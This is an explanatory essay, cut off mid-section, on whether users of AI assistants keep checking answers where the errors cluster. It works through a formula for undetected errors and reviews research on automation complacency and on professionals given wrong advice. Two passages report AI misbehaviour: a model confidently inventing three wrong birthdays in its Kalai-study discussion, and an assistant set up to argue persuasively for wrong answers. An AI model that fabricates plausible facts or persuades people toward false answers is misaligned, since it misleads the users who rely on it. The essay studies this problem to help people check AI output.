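# Whether users check AI output where its errors concentrate

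## The claim and the terms it needs

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers questions in ordinary language, and some of its answers are wrong. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue a piece of writing. Each time, the user has to decide whether to check the answer before acting on it. Checking often takes longer than asking, so few people check everything. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a US survey in which 13% of those who answered a question about checking wrote that they always did it.

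The harm from unchecked answers depends on which answers go unchecked. If users skip checking only answers that are correct, they save time and miss no errors. The worry is that after long use they will check least where the errors are. Researchers had a similar worry about autopilots and plant controls long before chatbots existed.

In this invented example, a bookkeeper at a small firm that imports nuts and dried fruit starts using an AI assistant in January. She asks it about matters she half knows already, such as how to word a payment reminder or what a standard shipping term means. She opens the links under its answers, and the answers prove correct. By March she opens a link only when an answer surprises her, and by May she has more or less stopped, which is not unreasonable after two hundred good answers. In June the firm changes supplier, and she asks how long an importer has to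 keep test certificates for one kind of nut from one particular country. The assistant answers twelve months, in a tidy paragraph like all the others. That figure comes from a version of the regulation that lawmakers have since replaced, and the right answer is thirty-six months. Without checking, she sets a reminder to throw the certificates out after a year.

Nothing alerts her, so she counts the June answer as another success, which makes her a little less likely to check the next one.

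Two real users have each described only part of this sequence. One respondent quoted by Kelley and colleagues wrote, "At first I would check the results of AI," and then explained that long use had brought more trust. A student interviewed in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) at first accepted a wrong answer on an unfamiliar point of tax law.

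### Four premises

The sequence needs four things to be true.

1. Checking falls with experience: the longer people use an assistant, the smaller the share of its answers they check.
2. Their questions become harder or more niche. A niche question is one on a matter that the model's training text rarely covers.
3. Models err more often on such questions than on everyday ones.
4. The checks that people still make do not move to the questions where errors are more common.

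If all four hold, undetected errors accumulate. An undetected error is a wrong output that the user accepts, either without checking it or after a check that missed the error. The assistant still seems reliable, because users mostly learn of errors by checking, and the few checks they still make are mostly of correct answers. More practice may not fix this by itself. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to the quality of an assistant's advice only when the experimenters told them the right answers.

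A mismatch exists when a user does not concentrate their checking on the kinds of question where errors are most frequent or most serious. A kind of question is a group of queries with a similar error rate, such as common facts or long coding tasks. Drift occurs when that mismatch grows as the user gains experience. A newcomer who checks at random has a mismatch but has not drifted.

Any of the premises can fail while the others hold. If the bookkeeper still opens every third source in June, as she did in January, but her questions have moved to where the errors are, more errors get past her even though she is no less careful. If she checks less but her questions stay the same, the loss is small because the answers are nearly always right. Arguably she was checking too much in January. If models are as accurate on obscure rules as on payment reminders, her trust is just as justified on the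 new questions, and the change in questions adds no harm beyond that of checking less.

The most interesting failure is that of the fourth premise. A bookkeeper who keeps only a few checks, and spends them all on questions like the one in June, may let fewer errors through than she did at the start, for a fraction of the effort. A study that merely counts checks cannot tell her apart from someone who has stopped looking. (How far the undetected errors rise or fall depends on how checking rates and error rates combine for each kind of question.)

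The third premise is that models err more on some kinds of question than on others, and this can remain true as models improve. A new model may err less on everything and still err more on rare matters than on common ones.

### Trust, reliance, checking and calibration

Trust is the belief that the system will be right, and reliance is acting on its output. The standard source for this distinction is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and lists factors that can keep reliance from matching trust, such as workload and lack of time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people can rely on a system they do not trust. For example, a clerk ten minutes from a deadline may well send off an answer she doubts.

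Checking, or verification, is any act that could reveal an error in an output. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) gives examples such as comparing an answer with outside sources or asking an expert. Recomputing a result, testing code, and reading the work closely also count.

Close reading is on that list, but it works as a check only for a reader who knows enough to notice an error. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who were familiar with a problem could judge the AI's answer without any explanation, while those with no idea how to solve it depended on the system. So the bookkeeper's checking may have dropped further than her clicks suggest. In January she checked every payment reminder just by reading it, and although she read as carefully in June, she could no longer find errors that way.

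It is not safe to infer how much users check AI output from how much they trust it, or the reverse. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, found no detectable link between the two among 153 frequent chatbot users, although the study measured each with a single survey item and so cannot rule out a weak link.

The checking rate is the share of outputs of a given kind that a user checks. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user recognises as wrong when checking them. One student interviewed for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* treated agreement between different AI responses as a check. Comparing responses this way raises the checking rate but misses any mistake the responses share. Researchers can measure the detection rate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs and counting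 how many the checkers catch.

Calibration is agreement between confidence, stated or felt, and the frequency of being right. A user who feels 90% sure of each of 100 answers is well calibrated overall if 90 of them are right, but can still be poorly calibrated on some kinds of question. Suppose the 90 consist of 78 right answers to 80 familiar questions and 12 right answers to 20 niche ones. The user is then slightly underconfident about the familiar answers and much too confident about the niche ones, two in five of which are wrong.

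This user lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, the degree to which trust follows the capability of each function of a system and not just of the system as a whole. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study in explainable AI, describes a similar aim, which is for users to recognise when a system is reliable and when it is not. Raising or lowering their average trust does not achieve this.

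### What drift is not

Several better-known problems resemble drift, and some of them feed it.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has so far worked well. Lee and See recount an accident in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Complacency corresponds only to the fall in checking in the chain, since the work need not become harder to understand. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older experiments, places it more narrowly in settings where several tasks compete for an operator's attention.

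Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a pharmacist who sees no warning on the screen may therefore not read the patient's list of medicines. This can happen on the pharmacist's first day with the software, so the bias doesn't depend on a history of good results.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "overreliance" to mean accepting an incorrect recommendation. The student with the tax-law answer overrelied on a single answer. Drift is a trend across many answers, so one acceptance isn't enough to establish it.

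Loss of skill is different again because it can lower a user's detection rate without changing their checking rate. A programmer who has let an assistant write every database query for a year may check queries as often as before but no longer see at a glance that one of them is faulty.

Drift does not require any of these failings. A conscientious person with every skill intact will drift if she starts asking new kinds of questions but keeps her old checking habits.

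### Four meanings of "harder"

The argument relies on two claims, that users' questions get harder and that models err more on harder questions. The claims can be combined only if "harder" means the same thing in both, and people use the word for at least four different properties.

In the everyday sense, a difficult question is one that people find difficult, which is an unreliable guide to where a model will fail. In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), people did relatively better than models on addition and relatively worse on fractions. On the word puzzles in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, while human solvers found them easy. Difficulty for people overlaps only partly with difficulty for models, so a user who checks whatever would have been hard for a person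 will check some of the answers that need it and miss others.

Or the subject may be rare in training text, which makes the question niche. Rarity has a much more direct link to error. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that a model is more likely to fabricate something about a concept the rarer that concept is in its training data. It names healthcare and law as fields full of rare terms where users turn to models because they lack the expertise.

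The chance of at least one error also rises with a document's length. A document with 50 claims, each 99% likely to be right, has roughly a 40% chance of containing an error if the errors are independent. They may not be, since *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that errors snowball within long answers. A longer document also takes more work to check in full, which gives people a reason not to do it.

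The stakes of a question depend on how much harm an error would do, not on how likely an error is. For example, the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller is a high-stakes question, but countless texts cover it. Many people let the stakes guide their checking. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reported never trusting ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially in unfamiliar areas, but relying on it heavily for everyday ones. This is a sensible way to limit damage, but it does nothing about errors on questions that do not look important, such as how long to keep some certificates.

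The bookkeeper's question was rare but short, and anyone with the current regulation open could have answered it in a minute. Therefore, evidence that experienced users bring longer tasks to an assistant would not show that they ask more questions like hers.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Writing well about a subject is some evidence that a person knows it, but much weaker evidence that a language model does. A model learns both style and facts from text. Spelling, grammar and the tone of a legal summary appear very often and follow patterns. The retention period for one kind of certificate may appear only once, and no pattern lets a model work it out from other retention periods.

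Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turn this into a lower bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. For arbitrary facts of this sort, the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays.

Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess can only help the score. In May 2025 they asked one model, without web search, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Its three attempts gave three different wrong dates. Each was in the requested day-and-month format, and a reader who did not know the birthday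 would have had no reason to doubt any of them. Web search helps because an assistant can look up a rare fact, although the page it finds may be out of date.

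## How checking rates and error rates combine

How many errors get past a user depends on four numbers for each kind of question: the share of the user's queries that are of that kind (w), the error rate on them (e), the checking rate (v) and the detection rate (d). The user catches any given error with probability v × d, so the share of all queries that end in an undetected error, U, is

U = sum over kinds of question of w × e × (1 − v × d)

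The formula assumes that, within each kind of question, users are equally likely to check right and wrong answers. A user who is good at spotting odd-looking answers will catch more errors than it predicts. To account for this, one can split the answers to a kind of question into odd-looking and normal-looking ones.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant gets 2% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones wrong, and a user spots 80% of the errors in the answers she checks. (These figures are invented.) At first, a fifth of her questions are hard, and she checks half of the answers to each kind. Out of 1,000 answers, 16 answers to easy questions and 40 to hard ones are wrong. She catches 40% of these 56 errors and misses about 34, or 3.36% of all answers.

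A year later, half of her questions are hard, and she checks only 20% of the answers. Now 110 answers in 1,000 are wrong. She catches 16% of these and misses about 92.

| Situation | Hard questions | Easy answers checked | Hard answers checked | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 50% | 50% | 3.36% |
| Only the questions change | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.60% |
| Only the checking changes | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4.70% |
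| Both change | 50% | 20% | 20% | 9.24% |
| Both change, all checks on hard answers | 50% | 0% | 40% | 7.80% |
| Both change, model makes a third of the errors | 50% | 20% | 20% | 3.08% |

The change in her questions alone nearly doubles the undetected errors, and the fall in checking alone raises them by 40%. Because the two effects multiply (1.96 × 1.4 = 2.75), there is no single right way to divide the total increase between them. Checking less adds 1.3 percentage points if her questions stay the same and 2.6 points if they have already become harder. An experiment that gives people the same tasks throughout can measure only the 1.3-point increase.

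Aiming the remaining checks helps less than one might hope. Even if she uses all of them on hard questions, 60% of the hard answers go unchecked, and 7.8% of all answers are undetected errors. To get back to 3.36%, she would have to check 95.5% of the hard answers, which is almost as many checks as she made at the start. If she checked hard and easy answers at the same rate, she would have to check 87% of all answers. Aiming helps much more if her mix of questions has not changed. Only a fifth of them are then hard, so checking 20% of answers covers every hard one. Undetected errors fall to 2.4%, below the original 3.36%, with less than half as many checks as she made at the start.

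The last row of the table assumes a better model, with both error rates divided by three. Drift has still occurred, with hard answers that she does not check rising from 10% of her queries to 40%, but fewer errors get past her than at the start. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a reason for dividing both rates by the same factor. In this economic model, an AI knows the answers at scattered points and has to guess in between, like a bridge whose planks sag between its pylons. If the spans are 2 and 8 metres long, doubling the pylons cuts them to 1 and 4 metres, but a person walking across still spends 80% of the way on the long ones. Similarly, more knowledge reduces the AI's error everywhere but leaves its relative unevenness unchanged.

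The margin in the last row is small, though. If she stops checking altogether because the model is better, undetected errors come to 3.67%, slightly more than she started with.

### When a check is worth making

None of this means that she ought to check everything. A check is worth making only if

believed error rate × detection rate × loss from a missed error > cost of the check

Suppose a missed error takes 20 minutes to repair and a check takes one minute. Checking an easy answer saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.32 minutes of repair on average, less than the minute the check takes. Checking a hard answer saves 3.2 minutes. The break-even error rate is 6.25%, so a user who knew both error rates would check every hard answer and no easy ones.

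A fall in checking therefore counts as complacency only relative to some best policy. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the optimal monitoring for a flight simulation with one automated task before judging what people did. The optimum in that setting did not depend on how reliable the automation was, but for checking AI output it does, because the gain from a check is proportional to the error rate.

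The time and money a check takes matter as much as the error rate, and hard answers often take longer to check. If checking a hard answer takes more than 3.2 minutes, skipping the check is the right decision even for someone who knows that one such answer in five is wrong. Some users reach that point sooner than others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists obstacles that make checking slow and expensive in poorer regions, including unreliable connections, costly mobile data, paywalled journals and a lack of local reference sources.

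Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a fuller version of the rule for an employee who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. In their model, a worker who catches an error has to redo the task and may also get it wrong. Their "verification surplus" is the AI's error rate, times the chance of detecting an error, times the net value of redoing the task, minus the cost of checking. If even the first bit of checking effort lowers this surplus, the best amount of checking is none.

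That can happen simply because the AI improves. Under their default figures, if an AI is right 65% of the time, some checking is worthwhile for a worker of middling speed if the worker's full effort would catch more than about 26% of the errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that threshold rises to about 71%. A worker whose full effort would catch half of the errors would therefore check the first AI's work but not the second's, without laziness or misplaced trust.

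The worker's best choice may still be bad for the employer, who usually loses more from a mistake. If a missed error loses the worker 20 minutes but loses the employer 200, the employer would want a check on any question with an error rate above 0.6%, including the easy ones. Huang and colleagues call the result rational over-delegation.

They also show that a real detection rate may be far from the 80% assumed above. They fitted the model to one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without an AI's help, and estimated that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, despite spending close to the longest checking time in the data. At that detection rate, and with the same costs as before, checking would be worthwhile only if the AI were wrong more than half the time. The estimate covers a single clinician and comes from the model's equations rather than from direct observation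 of the errors the clinician caught.

Users can also ignore an output. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), an economic model of AI-written papers, readers choose between trusting a paper, ignoring it and verifying it. Verifying is worthwhile only when readers have a middling level of confidence in a paper, since they would rather ignore one that is probably wrong and trust one that is probably right. This middle range narrows as verification takes more time or effort, and eventually disappears. If a right answer is worth 20 minutes of a reader's time, a wrong one wastes 20, and a check always finds the error, the range disappears when a check takes ten minutes. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models people who receive AI advice before deciding how much effort to put into gathering information for themselves. The advice changes how much they gather, and their decisions can be worse than without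 it.

### One belief for every question

The rule for when to check runs on the error rate that the user believes, which she has to learn from experience. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes a simple formula for this learning. The theory is mainly about what people can still judge for themselves after practising with an assistant, but it starts from how reliable they think the assistant is. A person begins with a prior reliability, which counts as much as some number of observed answers (its weight). After that,

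perceived reliability = (weight × prior reliability + right answers seen) / (weight + all answers seen)

Suppose a new user expects the assistant to be right 80% of the time and gives that expectation a weight of 10. She believes one answer in five is wrong, so she checks everything. She then asks 100 easy questions and sees that 98 answers are right. The assistant's perceived reliability is now (10 × 0.8 + 98) / (10 + 100) = 0.964. At a believed error rate of 3.6%, she expects a check to take one minute and save 0.58 minutes, so she stops checking, which is the right decision for easy questions.

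Then she starts asking hard questions, where the true error rate is 20%. The formula uses a single error rate for the whole assistant, so she still uses 3.6%. Each check she skips would have taken one minute and saved her 3.2 minutes on average.

If she held a separate belief for each kind of question, the same evidence would lead her to skip the easy checks and make the hard ones. Her believed accuracy would be 0.964 for easy questions and still 0.8 for hard ones, because she has seen no hard answers yet. A pooled belief can also cause too much checking. If she saw the outcomes of a long run of questions, half easy and half hard, her believed error rate would settle near 11%, and she would waste a minute checking every easy answer.

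Pooling experience across different kinds of question can be reasonable. Users can't judge an assistant's reliability from scratch for each new question, and an assistant that does well on shipping terms probably does well on payment terms too. But it is hard to know which questions are alike, and how people generalise from one kind to another is an empirical matter.

*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates a user of a search service who holds a separate belief for each combination of subject and source, such as medical answers written by an AI. The simulated user accepts, verifies or discards each result depending on that belief, the stakes and a limit on effort. It verified 34.5% of results, against 70.2% without the limit. But beliefs have to be divided according to error rates, and dividing them by subject would not have helped the bookkeeper, because payment reminders and certificate rules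 could both come under "trade".

Gans considers how a user could learn where an AI is reliable. Evaluating an answer teaches the user only about similar tasks and doesn't change their beliefs about other tasks. Gans's user is cautious and avoids untested tasks, so they may never discover that a new model has become good at them. The bookkeeper knows just as little about untested tasks but assumes the AI does them well, so she makes the opposite mistake of relying on it for tasks it does badly.

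### A simulated fall in checking

Trattner also specifies how perceived reliability affects checking. If a task cannot be done without a check, the probability of checking is 1. Otherwise it falls as perceived reliability rises. The simulations use an S-shaped curve,

probability of checking = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × (1 − r) + c − k)))

where r is perceived reliability, c is the person's confidence in their own judgment and k is the effort that the check takes. The number a sets how often people check an assistant they believe to be always right, and b sets how strongly doubt increases checking. With a and b in the middle of Trattner's ranges (−2 and 12.5), and an average person and check, a rise in perceived reliability from 0.8 to 0.964 cuts the probability of checking from 62% to 18%. Unlike the break-even rule, the curve has no point at which checking stops dead.

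Trattner ran the model with 1,000 sets of parameter values. The simulated people judged 24 claims over three weekly sessions, with an assistant's verdict on each. In one condition, they started from a stated error rate between 10% and 30%, but the assistant never erred. When they gave the stated rate the weight of 2 to 10 answers, the share of claims they checked fell from 44% in the first session to 25% in the third. When they gave it the weight of 20 to 30 answers, the share fell from 52% to 38%. They checked more when the assistant did err, averaging 57% of claims over the sessions, compared with 40% when it never erred.

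These are simulations with no human participants. Trattner chose the parameter ranges without estimating them from data, and checking falls as perceived reliability rises because the curve is defined that way. The results show how fast checking could fall if people worked this way.

The rest of the theory suggests that the checking rate v and the detection rate d may not be independent. Each check is practice in applying a rule of evidence, and people who practise less are worse at judging claims later. If the user in the worked example also lost skill, and her detection rate fell from 80% to 60%, undetected errors in the later situation would rise from 9.24% to 9.68%. The rise is small only because she checks so little by then.

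### When missed errors look like successes

In Trattner's setting, a correct explanation from another source follows every claim, so people find out whether the assistant was right even when they did not check. Trattner explicitly excludes everyday use in which errors go unnoticed. The prospects are worse there because users count the errors they miss as successes, as the bookkeeper did.

The user with a perceived reliability of 0.964 has moved on to hard questions. If someone told her the right answer each time, her single pooled figure would drop below the break-even point after about 21 hard questions, and she would start checking again. Without feedback or checks, she counts the same 21 questions as successes, and her figure rises to 0.97. She has no reason to resume checking until she learns of an error some other way, such as from an inspector's letter.

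Checking some answers does not necessarily solve the problem. In the worked example, the user catches 2.24 errors per 100 queries at first and 1.76 a year later. The errors she catches suggest that the assistant's accuracy has risen from 97.8% to 98.2%, but its actual accuracy on her questions has fallen from 94.4% to 89%.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* gives some idea of how much feedback matters. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant set up to argue for right or wrong answers. When they got feedback after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, so the assistant that was always wrong did no worse. Participants had only five conversations, and the instructions in the first two experiments didn't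 allow them to look anything up. The comparison is therefore close to the case of a user who never checks, and is less informative about one who checks occasionally.

Trattner's formula gives every answer equal weight, but an error that people notice may count for more. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), an experiment with an overconfident AI, participants' general trust moved further after a wrong answer than after a right one (the fitted learning rates were 0.46 and 0.29). A user who catches one mistake might therefore start checking again fairly quickly.

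A careful user could also discount the answers she has not checked. Zerhoudi's simulated user does this, giving an unverified answer 0.3 of the weight of a verified one. This slows the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose our user keeps a separate belief about hard questions, starting at 0.8 with a weight of 10, but is too busy to check any answers for a month. If none of the errors is obvious, about 73 unchecked answers will move her belief past the break-even point even with the discount, and by the end of the month she will no longer think that hard answers need checking.

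### What a clean record can prove

Suppose instead that a user has thoroughly checked 100 easy answers and found them all right. The error rate could still be above zero. If it were 3%, the chance of getting 100 right answers in a row would be about 5% (0.97^100). The rule of three uses this reasoning to give 3/n as the approximate upper limit of a 95% confidence interval when an event has not occurred in n trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who may otherwise take a run of operations without a complication as proof of safety, and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

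The limit applies only to the kind of case in the record. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, describes applying the rule to subgroups of patients, for instance by age. If 3,000 adults take a drug and none of them develops liver damage, the risk for adults is probably below 0.1%, but the risk for children is as uncertain as before. Similarly, 100 right answers to easy questions put the error rate on easy questions below about 3% but give no information about the rate on hard ones.

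The upper limit is also higher than a best guess of the error rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits in later decisions to be conservative may backfire. After 40 right answers, the rule of three gives a limit of 7.5%, which is above the break-even rate, so a user relying on it would check every easy answer. Trattner's formula, with the same prior as before, gives an error rate of 4%, and a user relying on that estimate would skip those checks.

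The rule also assumes that the user would have noticed an error. When a trial reports no harmful effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough its methods for detecting them were. If a user checks 20% of answers and recognises 80% of the errors among them, she has a 16% chance of noticing each error. If she notices no errors in 100 answers, the upper limit on the error rate is 3% divided by 0.16, or about 19%, which is nearly the error rate of the hard questions in the worked example. If she checks nothing, and errors don't become apparent in some other way, the fact that she noticed none sets no upper limit on the error rate.

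## Automated decision aids before chatbots

Since at least the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on how closely people watch a machine with a good record, often with students at simulated controls. These experiments bear on the first premise, that checking falls with experience. Unlike in most studies of office work, the experimenter decides when the machine fails and so knows exactly which failures each person missed.

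### Missed faults in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three jobs to do at once on a computer screen. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervise a program that monitored four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The program fixed most of them, but when it missed one, the person was supposed to notice the gauge's stray pointer and press a key. A fault that nobody noticed went away after ten seconds.

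For some participants, the program's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of this group and nine of the 16 for the other half. For everyone else, it alternated between the two levels from block to block. The constant and alternating groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later one. The alternating group was soon catching more than 80% of the faults the program missed, while the constant group caught far fewer. For the last 20 minutes, the program stopped working altogether. The constant group then improved but still did not catch up.

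The researchers had predicted the gap, reasoning that people settle early on a view of a machine that always behaves the same way and then stop questioning it, but keep questioning a machine that behaves inconsistently.

They were surprised that people whose program overlooked seven faults in every block were no more alert than people whose program overlooked two, although with about six people in each subgroup, only a large difference would have shown up. One possible reason is that an unnoticed fault left no trace. An operator who was looking at the fuel tanks when it occurred could not learn how often the program failed, and was in much the same position as the bookkeeper with her certificates.

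*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the best-known account of this work, reports two experiments with 40 people in all. The gap between constant and alternating reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. It disappeared when operators only had to watch the gauges, because they then caught the faults very efficiently with either program. The operators could evidently doubt the machine, but did so less when something else needed their attention. Someone who asks a chatbot a question while answering e-mails is closer to the operators with three jobs than to those with one.

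These experiments are weaker evidence of a decline than they first appear to be. The 1992 report describes the constant group's performance as staying low, not getting worse, and the gap between the groups grew at least partly because the alternating group improved. The experiments also measured how many faults people caught, not how often they looked.

### Whether looking away was a mistake

The main criticism rests on that last point. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argued that missed faults do not prove complacency, because even an operator who divides her attention optimally among several tasks will miss some.

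The flight simulation illustrates their argument. To be sure of seeing every ten-second fault, a person would have to glance at the gauges at least 60 times in ten minutes. With the more reliable program, those glances would catch two faults. Participants were also told to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, although they were warned that the program was imperfect and needed supervision. Those who looked at the gauges only occasionally were therefore partly following instructions.

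*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies its calculated optimum to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, which makes growing complacency an unlikely explanation for their poor results.

I think the critics are right about the trend but less convincing about the level. In the 1992 experiment, the alternating group caught many more faults than the constant group and did no worse at the joystick or the fuel tanks. The constant group could apparently have done the same, so I doubt that their way of dividing attention was the best available.

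### Counting the checks themselves

A research group in Berlin partly avoided this difficulty by recording what people looked at. Participants ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis and proposed a repair, and the participant could accept the diagnosis or verify it first. The readings needed to verify it were hidden on the screen, and each click uncovered one for ten seconds. This let the researchers see what share of the necessary readings a person had opened before accepting the diagnosis.

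In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used this set-up with 88 engineering students, some of whom worked with the aid for two hours. Among those who saw one correct diagnosis after another, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but checking did not fall significantly. If the first premise holds in its simple form, these students should have opened fewer and fewer readings. Students who had not seen the aid fail opened 92% of the necessary readings on average.

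Near the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Among students who had never seen it fail, 27% of those who had seen five correct diagnoses accepted the wrong one, compared with 14% of those who had seen twenty. The effect of a longer good record was not significant, and the difference between these two groups was the opposite of what the theory predicts.

A single earlier failure mattered much more. Students who received a wrong diagnosis at the start opened 97% of the readings from then on. Only two of these 44 students (4.5%) accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the others (20.4%). Their trust slowly recovered as the aid kept working, but the extra checking lasted the whole session.

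Two hours in a laboratory may be a poor guide to five months at a desk, so the study doesn't show that checking never falls. The students were paid to take part, had practised diagnosing faults by hand and passed a test of it, and had just been warned to verify every diagnosis.

The click records also showed a kind of failure that a count of checks would miss. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of these five seemed to have had little or no awareness of what they had seen. They had kept checking out of habit after they stopped paying attention to the results. In the formula, they would have a detection rate of zero despite a perfect checking rate.

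### Training, warnings and expertise

If one failure makes people careful for hours, an obvious remedy is to show them some failures in training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this on the same spacecraft simulation with 24 students, later excluding one. All the students were told that the aid could fail, but it failed in training for only half of them, giving no output during two of the ten faults.

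In the main session, the aid eventually failed again to report a fault. Of the participants who had only heard about such failures, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The two groups did about equally well at the next unreported fault, because by then everyone had experienced a failure.

The training also worked only for the kind of failure people had experienced. The last fault of the session came with a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it, with no difference between the groups. Training with missed alarms had taught people to watch for missed alarms but had not changed how much they checked diagnoses, which stayed at about 60% of the necessary readings. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, practice with wrong diagnoses improved the checking of diagnoses but apparently not the watch for missed alarms.

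On the same spacecraft task, the acceptance rate was 74% in one study and about 13% in the other. Because results vary this much between similar experiments, no single percentage from this literature is a reliable estimate of how often people accept a wrong answer from a chatbot.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also states that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The Berlin results suggest that the claim about training is too sweeping, since experience of failures reduced specific errors, though it did not eliminate them.

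Warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which lay people did a simulated medical task with an AI's help, and warning them about its errors made them less likely to adopt its bias. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since doctors treating real patients may respond differently. Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist who has studied how teachers review AI grades, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong," and argues that people need to see how their own judgment is likely to go wrong.

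### Why rarer errors are harder to spot

Even when people look, they are more likely to miss things they seldom find, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

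Part of the explanation is that people who rarely find anything learn to give up sooner. Because a quick "nothing there" is nearly always correct, they answer faster and faster, until they no longer search long enough to find a tool. Later experiments by Wolfe and others (2007) suggested that people also require stronger evidence before reporting a target.

If the effect carries over to AI output, people will catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves. For example, someone who read 1,000 answers and missed errors at the rates Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found would catch a smaller share of them when the system was more accurate.

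| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors | Share missed | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The better system is still much safer, with three missed errors instead of 35. But errors have fallen fifty-fold and missed errors only about twelve-fold, so the reader now catches a smaller share of the errors. Each check is also less worthwhile, because there are fewer errors to find and the reader is worse at finding them.

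The effect could be worse than the table suggests for a user whose questions change. The bookkeeper had read two hundred good answers before the June answer. If her alertness depends on how often she has met errors overall, rather than in answers about certificates, she will read a risky answer with the same low alertness as a safe one. This is my extrapolation, and the search experiments did not test it.

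The analogy calls for caution. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last response, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses. Wolfe's later experiments found the effect harder to eliminate. The effect concerns noticing something amid clutter, so it should matter most when someone checks an answer by reading it closely. The bookkeeper needs no special alertness to see that thirty-six is not twelve once the current regulation is open at the right page. Airports, where weapons are extremely rare, counter the problem by inserting fictional ones into the X-ray images, a form of seeded error.

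### Professionals with wrong advice in front of them

In several recent experiments, professionals received wrong advice. Unlike students at a spacecraft simulator, professionals have reputations to protect and patients they could harm.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, even the most experienced were right only 45.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the least experienced.

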